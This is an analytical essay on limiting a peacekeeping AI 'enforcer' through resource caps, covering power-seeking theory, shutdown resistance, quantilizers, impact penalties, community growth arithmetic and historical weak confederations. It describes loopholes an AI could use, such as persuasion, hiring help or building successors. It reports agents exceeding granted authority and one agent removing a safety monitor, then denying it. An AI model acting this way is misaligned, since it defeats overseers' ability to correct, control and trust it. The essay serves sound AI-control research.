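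Persuasion is the hardest loophole to close, because nobody can measure influence. An enforcer with few powers could talk communities into acting for it or raising its caps. When Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's plan on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, one reader saw this weakness in the Nanny's inhibition against doing what most people would oppose. Whether people object depends heavily on how a plan is presented. The Nanny could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking steps, and people might come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. Communities could restrict an enforcer to short, standard notices that state the violation, the evidence and the remedy it demands. That would also prevent it from negotiating, which is often the easiest way to end a dispute.

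| Limit | What inspectors can check | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen software | Fingerprint of the approved version | More copies, tools or thinking time |
| No self-modification | Changes to code, scores on separate abilities | Building a successor |
| Training only for the task | Performance on other tasks | Hiding abilities |
| Stunting | Processor speed, memory, incoming data | Inferring the missing information |
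| Computing power and energy | Chips, electricity, waste heat | Borrowing from communities |
| Budget | Accounts | Trading favours instead of money |
| Physical force | Weapons and convertible factories | Hiring help |
| Listed powers | Legal basis of each action | Reading the list broadly |
| Least privilege | Permissions held and used | Persuading somebody else to act |

### Why an enforcer might want to break its limits

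These loopholes matter only if the enforcer has a reason to look for them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI such a reason. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. The same applies to an enforcer, which can stop more violations with more warships and none after it has been dismantled. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* notes that researchers have predicted for decades that smarter AIs would learn to prevent their own shutdown for this kind of reason.

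Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can bring about any of ten final outcomes, one of which is being shut down, and its goal gives each outcome a different score. Of all the ways to assign those scores to the outcomes, only a tenth give shutdown the highest score. In the rest, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. More generally, if one action can lead to a copy of every outcome another action can lead to, plus others, the first action is at least as good for at least half of the arrangements of any goal's scores.

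The theorem applies only if the world has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them and chooses perfectly, and its options have the required symmetry. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care enough about the distant future. Real AI systems see only part of the world and choose imperfectly, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem also counts every arrangement of scores equally, whereas builders try to train a particular goal. Still, it shows that builders cannot assume a goal is safe merely because it doesn't mention power.

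*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Peter Salib, gives a reason to expect more restraint. People worry that a more capable AI might not share their goals and might harm them. An AI considering whether to improve itself faces the same danger from the improved version. If it doesn't know how to pass on its goals reliably, it may decide not to take the risk.

This could make an enforcer reluctant to build a successor, which is the loophole inspectors would find hardest to monitor. But the argument assumes that the enforcer can't solve the alignment problem. An AI that learned how to preserve its goals in a successor would lose this reason for caution, and one about to be conquered might accept the risk. The argument also gives an enforcer little reason to avoid acquiring warships or more chips of the same kind, which need not change its goals. So there is still a case for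 strict resource caps, even if one is hopeful that the enforcer would refrain from self-improvement.

### Giving the enforcer a goal that asks for less

How the builders word the goal can greatly affect how much reason the enforcer has to exceed its caps. "Minimise violations" is about the worst choice. Suppose an enforcer expects ten violations a year with its current forces. It could reduce them to six by doubling its fleet, to one by watching everybody all the time, and to zero by disarming all the communities and running them itself. Each step would break a limit while bringing the enforcer closer to its goal.

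Nozick criticised the same kind of goal in moral philosophy, calling it "utilitarianism of rights". Someone who aims to minimise the total number of rights violations must violate one person's rights whenever that prevents more violations elsewhere. Nozick thought rights should instead constrain what anyone may do, whatever the total. Dalrymple's watchman, whose score cannot rise above zero, avoids some of this problem. But it can never be quite certain that nobody will violate a boundary, and more strength would always make it a little more certain.

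A better goal is to answer violations by a fixed procedure. For example, when a court confirms a violation, the enforcer warns the community, waits ten days, uses its assigned forces to disable the community's military shipyards, and reports back. It isn't rewarded for making violations rarer, so it gains nothing by buying more ships to prevent them. However, an aggressor can study the procedure and plan around it, and ten days is far too long in some emergencies. Wording the goal as a procedure is also not enough, because an AI that tried to maximise the chance of completing the procedure would still have a reason to acquire more ships. The AI has to treat the procedure as a description of what to do now, not as a future result to secure by any means.

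Researchers have proposed several designs that would make an AI pursue goals less relentlessly. The simplest is satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough. A satisficing enforcer might aim for no more than five violations a year. But taking over every community would also meet that target, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer a more modest plan. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that it might turn itself into a system that maximises, since that would also meet the target.

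Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a system with a mathematical limit on expected harm. It starts from a source of ordinary actions, such as the responses that experienced peacekeepers would suggest. The system ranks these responses by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, weighted by how often peacekeepers would suggest each one. No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the peacekeepers. For any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of copying a peacekeeper at random.

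If peacekeepers would suggest something disastrous once in a million decisions, an enforcer choosing from the best 1 per cent of their suggestions would pick a disastrous one at most once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could still be as high as 63 per cent. The enforcer would also be no more inventive than the best peacekeepers, while a hostile community's AI could search without such limits for an attack that no peacekeeper had considered.

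Another approach is to penalise the AI for its impact on the world. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli subtract points when an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Buying a fleet would greatly increase that ability, so the AI would lose many points. It might also lose many points for sinking an invader's fleet, because that leaves it with fewer opponents. If the penalty is large, the enforcer may let a conquest go ahead. Armstrong has also found that the AI can avoid the penalty by building a second system that holds the power while the AI's own abilities appear unchanged, a loophole like the one in a ban on self-modification.

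To keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) training them to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an enforcer has an even chance of running for five years or ten, and scores one point per year. Bribing a technician would lose it one point but raise the chance of ten years to 90 per cent. An agent that simply maximises its expected score would pay the bribe, because that score rises from 7.5 to 8.5. Thornley's agent compares five-year futures only with each other, and ten-year futures likewise. The bribe lowers the five-year score from 5 to 4 and the ten-year score from 10 to 9, so the agent refuses.

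In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a method for training an AI to be indifferent to how long it runs. Simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The method reduced an agent's reward each time it chose the same length of run again. The agents learned to vary the length nearly at random while still collecting coins effectively. They were far simpler than a system that commands warships, but the result shows that an AI can be good at a task without favoring longer or shorter runs.

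An enforcer of this kind would still need resource caps, because over any given length of time it does better with more ships. It would also make no more effort to stop an aggressor from switching it off than to stop a legitimate council, so the communities would have to protect the switch themselves, for instance by requiring many of them to turn their keys together.

### Is a capped enforcer easier to make safe?

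Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that capping an AI saves much work. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they suggested that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. Its builders would still have to specify exactly what it should protect and make sure it pursues that goal rather than a worse one. Readers of Althaus had made similar objections a year earlier. One argued that anyone who could program the right goals into a smarter-than-human AI would already have solved the hardest part.

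Goertzel's argument for the cap is his original one, that an AI which doesn't attempt radical self-improvement would be much easier to build. The reader who noticed the loopholes about persuasion replied that an AI's goals can drift without any change to its code, because the world and the meaning of its concepts change. For example, a Nanny that defined invasion as soldiers crossing a border would have to decide what the word meant once some communities consisted entirely of software. But the same reader thought a temporary freeze was probably a good safeguard while builders developed and tested an AI.

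Under Goertzel's time limit, a more intelligent AI must eventually replace the Nanny, but such an AI is one of the threatening technologies that the Nanny must prevent. Another reader compared the plan to the British income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed every year since.

The objection is strong against Goertzel's design because the Nanny controls surveillance and robots all over the world. With that much power, even a mildly superhuman AI must have almost exactly the right goals. The objection is weaker against an enforcer that also has few resources. If the communities can still overpower it, the enforcer's builders can make a mistake, notice it and try again. This replaces part of the problem of specifying perfect goals with the problem of making the caps hold, which includes detecting any successors the enforcer creates and any help it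 hires. Inspectors can make more progress on the second problem because they can at least look for chips, money and ships.

### Whether current models stay within bounds

AI companies already ask their models to respect limits of this kind. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down. Anthropic also hopes they will refuse power they shouldn't have, which for an enforcer would include extra warships offered by a community.

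OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version prohibits models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. As written, that would cover building a successor and hiring help. Models must also actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. But OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. If an enforcer worked this way, whoever gave it orders could waive the limit on side effects.

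Some rules that suit an assistant would work badly in an enforcer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to default to doing nothing when two of the most basic rules conflicted, but doing nothing during an invasion helps the invader. OpenAI now puts more weight on judgment, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions don't address. An enforcer would need this too, but the more freely it interprets what the communities intended, the more easily it can read a narrow mandate broadly.

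Models do not yet follow such rules reliably. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't fully reflect the new Spec. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which AI agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of cases. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had exceeded the bounds of their assigned work.

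None of these agents was an enforcer, and future training may produce more obedient ones. Many of the failures look more like attempts to finish a job than attempts to gain power. But an enforcer that exceeded its limits to finish a job could still start a war, so for now the communities would be unwise to rely on any cap that works only if the enforcer chooses to respect it.

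## What happens when a community outgrows the enforcer?

The strongest argument against fixed limits is that any community that keeps growing will eventually become stronger than the enforcer, however high the caps are. If the caps hold, the enforcer stays as strong as its builders made it, while the communities go on building factories and training better AI systems.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

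If an enforcer is fixed at strength 10 and a community starts at 1, the community reaches 5 after 2.3 doublings. At that point the enforcer loses the two-to-one lead that the earlier examples required for deterrence. After 3.3 doublings, the two are equally strong.

| The community's strength doubles every | The enforcer loses its two-to-one lead after | The two are equal after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 46 years | 66 years |
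| Year | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Month | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |

Raising the cap helps little. An enforcer ten times as strong would be outgrown only 3.3 doublings later, or 66 years at the slowest of these speeds and 14 weeks at the fastest. It would also start five times as strong as 20 communities of strength 1 combined, so they probably couldn't overrule it if it went wrong.

If all 20 communities grow at the same speed, each matches the enforcer after 3.3 doublings. Together they could easily overrule it, and any 19 could still contain the twentieth, but the enforcer could no longer count on deterring anyone by itself. If only one community grows, the other communities fall behind it too. After about 2.7 doublings, the growing community holds a quarter of the communities' combined strength, and the workable range closes. In that case, even a cap that the communities adjusted perfectly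 would fail only a third of a doubling later than the fixed one, or four months later if the community doubles every year.

### Growth that nobody notices in time

These figures assume that the enforcer always knows how strong the community is. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, and a community there that doubled every year would grow 18-fold before news of its first factories reached Earth. It would grow more than 300-fold before a response could arrive, even at the speed of light. If it doubled every 20 years, it would grow by only 16 per cent while the news was on its way, so a distant enforcer could cope with slow growth but not fast growth.

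On a single planet, the delay comes from measurement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. They published this judgment about 16 weeks after mid-July. A community whose strength doubled monthly would grow about 13-fold in that time. Anthropic had also given METR extensive access to private data, which a community trying to hide its growth would not do.

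Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming already differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which the researchers who ran it thought was too low, and an internal survey at Anthropic with an average of 4 times. An enforcer that misjudged a community's strength by the same factor would be off by nearly two doublings.

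### How a community could pull ahead

AI systems that help design better AI systems could make growth accelerate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. The estimate was 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast as before. They now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted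 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Better AI models do not immediately make a community stronger in every way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still do worse on work that takes judgment than on work a computer can check. A community also needs factories, energy and machines, which take time to build.

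In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what might happen once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. But if a country can spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, its growth may speed up as it gets larger. In Davidson's simplest equation, the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

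Suppose the community in the table takes 20 years to double its output for the first time and then keeps following this equation. It reaches half the enforcer's strength after 32 years and equals it after 36. Setting the enforcer's cap ten times as high would delay this by less than four years. The equation gives infinite output after 40 years, so real growth must eventually stop following it, but by then the community may be far stronger than the enforcer.

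Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others combined. The United States has about a quarter. However, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

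Davidson is most convinced by the objection that lagging countries can copy inventions instead of inventing their own. Much of the world's manufacturing would also probably stay where the factories and workers already are. The leader would have to stop its companies from selling new technology abroad, even though the sales would make the country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

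A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought copying would be less of an obstacle, because once AI systems do the research, no human holds the important secrets and spies have nobody to recruit. The reader thought even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, as long as other nations didn't attack it or impose a very strict embargo.

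Shared rules between communities could make that condition easier to meet. A ban on conquest would protect a community that was growing alarmingly fast but had harmed nobody. A limited enforcer might then be strong enough to stop smaller communities from attacking it early, but too weak to stop it once it had grown. The right to leave would help other communities keep up a little, because engineers who moved away would take their knowledge with them. But that wouldn't help an enforcer whose caps forbid it to adopt the new technology.

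Even a small community could overtake the rest if its robots and factories copied themselves fast enough. Davidson imagines a company that has $1 trillion of physical capital in a world with $400 trillion, and nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. He estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, and thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible only near the limits of technology. He would therefore bet against the company, though he later came to see its chances as somewhat better.

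A community could also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a community that captured all the Sun's energy could in principle grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. Rivals would try to prevent this, and Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the new resources. But even if each country's share only matched its share of world output, a temporary lead could become permanent.

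In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan Stone describes how a weaker party could overtake stronger rivals by quietly building solar collectors around the Sun while those rivals put all their resources into competing with one another on Earth. An earlier estimate put the construction time at about 36 years. Stone thinks advanced robots could work much faster unless they ran short of some rare material. He also thinks growth on Earth might decide the contest before anyone could build the collectors.

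Communities could also outgrow the enforcer by merging, even if none of them grows. If 20 communities each had strength 1, five could vote to unite and immediately have strength 5, while a bloc of 11 would hold more than half of the total. They might hesitate, because part of a bloc that outgrows everyone else could later outgrow the rest of the bloc. In Davidson's example, 51 people out of 100 leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. A common ideology could reassure members that this would not happen to them. The enforcer could hardly forbid such mergers without interfering in the self-government it is supposed to protect.

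### Letting the enforcer grow too

Neyman argues in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that the enforcer must improve itself. The enforcer blocks rivals that could overpower it, so if it never improved, it would keep everyone else's AI below the same level forever. If it has to stay twice as strong as any community, for example, growing from strength 10 to 100 lets it raise the limit on communities from 5 to 50.

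This keeps the peace without permanently holding the communities back, but it weakens external checks because the enforcer has to improve first. If 20 communities have each reached a strength of 5, their combined strength is 100. An enforcer that jumps from 10 to 100 would be as strong as all of them together until they catch up, and it could stop them from doing so. A smaller step, such as from 10 to 20, would be less dangerous because the communities together would still be five times as strong as the enforcer, and each would have room to double. But Neyman wants the enforcer to remain by far the most capable AI, which may rule out such a small lead.

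Inspectors would also have to examine every new version of the enforcer. After enough improvements, they might no longer understand its reasoning, and several apparently separate checks could then fail together, as Rost warned. Neyman worries less about this because his proposal assumes that people have basically worked out how to align AI.

Letting the enforcer earn its own income, as Neyman might, creates a similar problem, because the enforcer could outgrow all the communities without breaking any rules. If it grew by 10 per cent a year while they grew by 7 per cent, its strength relative to theirs would double about every 25 years.

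Auditing might reduce the enforcer's need to grow. If the enforcer has overseen the training of a community's AI and found that it will respect the shared rules, that AI need not be weaker than the enforcer. But the enforcer must be capable enough to judge the AI, and the community could train a second one in secret.

### Growth may level off

The arithmetic is less worrying if growth eventually stops. At technological maturity, a civilisation has made nearly all the useful inventions that physics allows. Davidson notes that a leader would then stop pulling ahead and others would catch up, unless the leader had already seized most of the resources. Strength would depend mainly on energy and matter, which outsiders can measure more easily than inventions.

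Expansion into space would also be slower than exponential growth. A civilisation spreading at a constant speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of its travel time, so after 1,000 years it needs another 260 to double that volume. A fixed cap on the enforcer could therefore last a long time, or indefinitely if every community had settled neighbours on all sides.

A community can outgrow a capped enforcer long before reaching maturity. Capturing all the Sun's energy might take a community through 30 doublings, and an enforcer that started ten times as strong would keep up for only the first 3.3. To still be twice as strong as the community at the end, the enforcer would have to start two billion times as strong, and a cap that high would not usefully limit it for most of that time.

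Forethought's nightwatchman proposal suggests delaying expansion to other stars until civilisation is near technological maturity, when people will know more about the dangers that nightwatchmen must prevent. They would also know how strong a community can become, which would help them choose a sensible cap. The delay would not help with growth inside the solar system, which comes first. AI progress shows little sign of levelling off so far. A summary of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

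### Defence may be easier than attack

A community that outgrows the enforcer still has to defeat the community it attacks. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, greater investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

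In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a border. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for at most 1 unit of force from either side, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has 1 unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where the defence is 0.1, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has 3, the attacker gets 1.2 through. But if each side has 5, the defender has 0.5 at every point, and nothing gets through because the attacker can send at most 1 unit to each.

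In the last case, extra forces would not help the attacker, because no more of them fit at the border. A small community with 5 units could hold off a neighbour of any size, so a neighbour outgrowing the enforcer would matter much less. But the model covers only one round of fighting. A much larger attacker might attack repeatedly, or invent weapons that pack more strength into the same space.

Cyberattacks follow a similar pattern. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker will on average have found 2.5 that the defender missed. If the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none it can use, however many researchers it employs. The defender keeps this advantage only until new software introduces new flaws.

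Missiles are different. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and stops 80 per cent of them, two missiles get through out of ten, and 200 out of 1,000. Enough interceptors might in theory form a solid wall, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones can hover and coordinate, so a wall of drones is more plausible, though far from certain.

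How long a fixed cap remains adequate depends partly on whether weapons favour attack or defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states choosing how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a few arms are enough to keep the peace. The worst outcomes come when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy armament and any wars are large. An enforcer with a low cap would struggle most then.

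Strong defences would also protect violators. An enforcer could not easily break into a fortified community to free people who wanted to leave. If the enforcer itself were fortified, the communities would struggle to remove it. Forethought adds that secure borders would not stop a race for unclaimed space, in which settlers might waste enormous amounts of energy to arrive first.

### A stronger community may keep the rules

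A community that outgrows the enforcer can break the rules, but it may not have a reason to. If it is a hundred times as rich as its neighbour, conquering that neighbour would add only 1 per cent to its wealth and might cost it more than that in lost trade. Davidson points out that a country could become dominant through growth without any aggression.

A community could come to dominate the others while obeying a ban on conquest. It might buy up their industries and claim most of the resources in space. The others would then be independent only for as long as it chose, which Pettit would not call freedom. An enforcer that dealt only with invasions and closed borders would still have no grounds to act.

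A dominant community's good intentions may not last, either. If it has a 1 per cent chance each decade of coming under leaders who want conquest, the chance of this happening at least once in 300 years is 26 per cent. Prussia belonged to the German Confederation for half a century before breaking it up in 1866. Relying on a dominant community's restraint is much like relying on an enforcer with a decisive advantage, except that nobody has trained the community to keep the rules or inspected its motives.

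### How strict is the conflict?

Communities might want a fixed cap on the enforcer, freedom to grow without limit themselves, and reliable enforcement, but the arithmetic suggests that they cannot have all three. Neyman gives up the cap. Stone's idea of limiting how much energy each community may control gives up unlimited growth. If communities keep both the cap and unlimited growth, enforcement may one day fail.

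The conflict is unavoidable only if the enforcer needs more strength as the communities grow. It may not need more if potential victims can secure their own borders. The power to hurt a community may also be enough, although a growing community can better defend whatever its leaders value.

The enforcer could also call on other communities. If 20 communities have each grown to a strength of 100 and one attacks, the other 19 have a combined strength of 1,900, so the enforcer's own strength of 10 hardly matters. Its main job would be to detect the violation and persuade the others to act. This fails if they are unwilling to fight or if one community is stronger than all the rest together.

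Removing the cap does not solve that last problem. If one community has 90 per cent of the communities' combined strength, an enforcer twice as strong as that community would be 1.8 times as strong as all of them together. It could protect the small communities from the large one, but the communities could not restrain it even by acting together. The more basic conflict is therefore among reliable enforcement, effective external checks on the enforcer and one community's unlimited growth relative to the others. Growth shared by all the communities is much less dangerous, provided the enforcer's strength can rise with theirs.

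## What happened to human enforcers that were kept weak?

Several times, governments have set up a common authority to keep the peace among themselves and deliberately kept it weak. The best-known of these authorities failed, but that may not be strong evidence against limiting an AI enforcer. Some of them had members with plenty of force who chose not to use it, and a stronger authority answering to the same members might have done no better.

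### The German Confederation

The German Confederation joined about 40 states from 1815 to 1866. Its two largest members, Austria and Prussia, were rivals, and neither wanted a central authority that could give it orders. The Confederation therefore had no field army in peacetime. If war came, each member would send a contingent, and Austria and Prussia would each supply three of the ten army corps. Serious preparations began only in 1841, and they assumed an attack by France, not a war between members.

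When a member broke federal law, the German Confederation's assembly, the Diet, could order a "federal execution", in which other members occupied the state, took over its government and repealed the offending laws. The Diet used this power against Brunswick in 1830 and Frankfurt in 1834. Its most impressive success came in December 1863, after Denmark adopted a constitution that tied the duchy of Schleswig more closely to Denmark. The Danish king was also Duke of Holstein, which belonged to the Confederation. About 12,000 soldiers from Saxony and Hanover marched into Holstein, and the Danish army left without a fight.

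Denmark faced those 12,000 soldiers and the much larger Austrian and Prussian armies behind them. Early in 1864 Austria and Prussia invaded Schleswig without the Diet's approval, and Prussia later made the Saxons and Hanoverians leave Holstein. The Confederation could enforce its rules only while its strongest members wanted it to.

In June 1866, when Austria and Prussia quarrelled over who should run the duchies, the Diet voted nine to six to mobilise against Prussia. Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved and defeated Austria and its allies within seven weeks.

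Austria and its German allies could field roughly as many soldiers as Prussia, but they lost because Prussia mobilised faster, had better rifles, and had an alliance with Italy that tied down part of the Austrian army. A more basic problem was that Austria and Prussia each held too large a share of the members' combined strength. In the earlier example of a workable range, the strongest member could hold at most a quarter. Austria supplied about 31 per cent of the federal army and Prussia about 26 per cent, and both had other troops besides. By that reckoning, an enforcer able to deter either of them would have been too strong for all the members together to overrule. Austria also presided over the Diet while being a party to the quarrel, so Prussia had little reason to accept the vote as impartial.

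A similar confederation had survived such a test 19 years earlier. Switzerland's central assembly also depended on troops from its members, the cantons. In 1847 it ordered seven Catholic cantons to dissolve an alliance they had formed. They refused, and the loyal cantons raised about 100,000 men and won in less than four weeks, with only about a hundred deaths. The seven cantons together had less than a fifth of the Swiss population. Bern, the largest canton, had about a fifth and fought for the assembly. The assembly could impose its decision with almost no force of its own because no single canton came close to matching the others.

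### The United States before and after 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States from 1781 to 1789, Congress could decide how much money and how many soldiers the country needed, but it had to requisition them from the states. Each state's quota of troops was set in proportion to its white population (Teaching American History, *Articles of Confederation*). Congress could not apply its laws to individual citizens or enforce them (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Articles of Confederation*). Americans had just rebelled against a distant government, and they put local priorities ahead of national ones and distrusted any national authority (Journal of the American Revolution, *Coercive Powers Amendment*, 2015).

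The states' contributions were unreliable even during the war. George Washington complained that one state would comply with a request from Congress, another would neglect it and a third would do half of it. According to the politician Oliver Ellsworth, quoted in *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty, 2009), some states did nothing after the war, and others that had begun to pay stopped once they saw that they were carrying the whole burden. Disobedience spread much as it did in Kleiman's unruly classroom, and de Figueiredo and Weingast later modelled this free-riding.

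Congress had no means of stopping this. In 1784 it cut its regular army to 80 men, who guarded military stores. It could try either to tax people directly or to coerce the states. In 1781 James Madison helped draft an amendment that would have let Congress use its army and navy to make states pay, but it never passed. By 1787 he had changed his mind. He told the Constitutional Convention that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment, and that the state would probably consider itself released from the union. Prussia reacted this way in 1866.

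The new Constitution avoided the problem by giving the federal government power over individuals. A court and a few marshals can collect a tax from one distiller, but collecting it from Pennsylvania might take an army. The government could also call on state militias. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington called up nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states, after a judge certified, as the law required, that the courts could not handle the rebellion. The rebels dispersed before the army reached them.

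An AI enforcer could use less force in the same way. Freezing the assets of the ten officials who ordered an attack takes far less force than defeating their community. But the enforcer would need authority over people inside every community, so to keep it weaker, the communities would have to give it a wider scope.

The American arrangement did not deter everyone. The regular army had about 16,000 soldiers when eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. The federal government won the ensuing war with about two million soldiers, nearly all recruited after the fighting started, and more than 600,000 people died on the two sides. The loyal states eventually made up for the federal government's weakness, but the seceding states had evidently not expected them to accept such losses to do so. An enforcer that relies on its members' strength deters a violator only if the violator expects the members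 to provide it.

*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money under the requisition system was a benefit, not a flaw. A state that can refuse to pay can check a central government with bad plans. But as Ellsworth observed, it could just as easily refuse to pay for a good plan and leave the cost to its neighbours. Communities that supply an enforcer's energy or money would have the same temptation, so they may want a rule that they can withhold supplies only by joint decision.

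### The League of Nations

The League of Nations was founded in 1920 without an army of its own. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes a proposal by Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister, to give it either an international force or national contingents, under a permanent staff that would also monitor members' armaments. The British and American delegations refused. President Woodrow Wilson argued that the American public would never accept foreign inspections of its military. The League's Covenant instead obliged members to cut off trade with an aggressor and allowed the Council only to recommend military action.

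The League did once assemble its own force. In December 1934 it sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to the Saar, a territory whose people were about to vote on whether to rejoin Germany. The League's historian F. P. Walters, whom Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote, wrote that fear of disorder ended as soon as the soldiers arrived and that they never had to use their weapons. But no powerful country wanted to disrupt the outcome. Germany was confident of winning the vote, and did so with over 90 per cent.

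In October 1935 Italy, which had supplied some of those soldiers, invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), a fellow member of the League. Within days the League found Italy to be the aggressor, and about 50 states later restricted trade with it. But the sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France hoped for Italy's help against Germany and feared that tougher measures would lead to war. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

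Members of the League of Nations could have made Italy's invasion of Ethiopia extremely difficult, but Britain and France did not try the measures most likely to work. Closing the Suez Canal would have forced Italian ships to sail around Africa. The Italian dictator Benito Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have made him withdraw within a week. He may have been exaggerating, because the United States was outside the League and its companies could have kept selling oil to Italy.

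The Spectator (1944) concluded that any future authority must have force of its own, because the League had relied on its members for force and met "unwillingness or bad faith". Abyssinia supports this conclusion only if the authority could have acted without the consent of Britain and France. The League's Council normally needed unanimity, so the two governments could have blocked the use of a League army as easily as they kept the canal open. To help Abyssinia, the League would have needed the power to override its strongest members, which is a much larger change than giving it soldiers.

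### The United Nations

The founders of the United Nations planned for it to have soldiers. Under Article 43 of its Charter, members undertook to make armed forces available to the Security Council by special agreement. By one estimate, reported by Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the United States expected to supply 20 divisions with more than 300,000 troops, 1,250 bombers, 2,250 fighters and a very large naval force. Members never concluded any of the agreements. As the Cold War began, the Soviet Union demanded equal contributions from the great powers, and the powers could not agree on what form the force should take.

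Much smaller forces met the same resistance. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the first UN secretary-general, proposed a guard of up to 5,000 people to supervise truces and referendums. He promised it would not be a striking force. The Soviet Union objected strongly and the United States, Britain and France had reservations, so Lie had to reduce the proposed guard to 800 people.

Even a full Article 43 force could not have restrained the most powerful members, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its use. The council has approved large wars against aggressors, notably in Korea in 1950 and over Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, but the United States led both with its own and allied forces. The Korean decision was possible only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the council.

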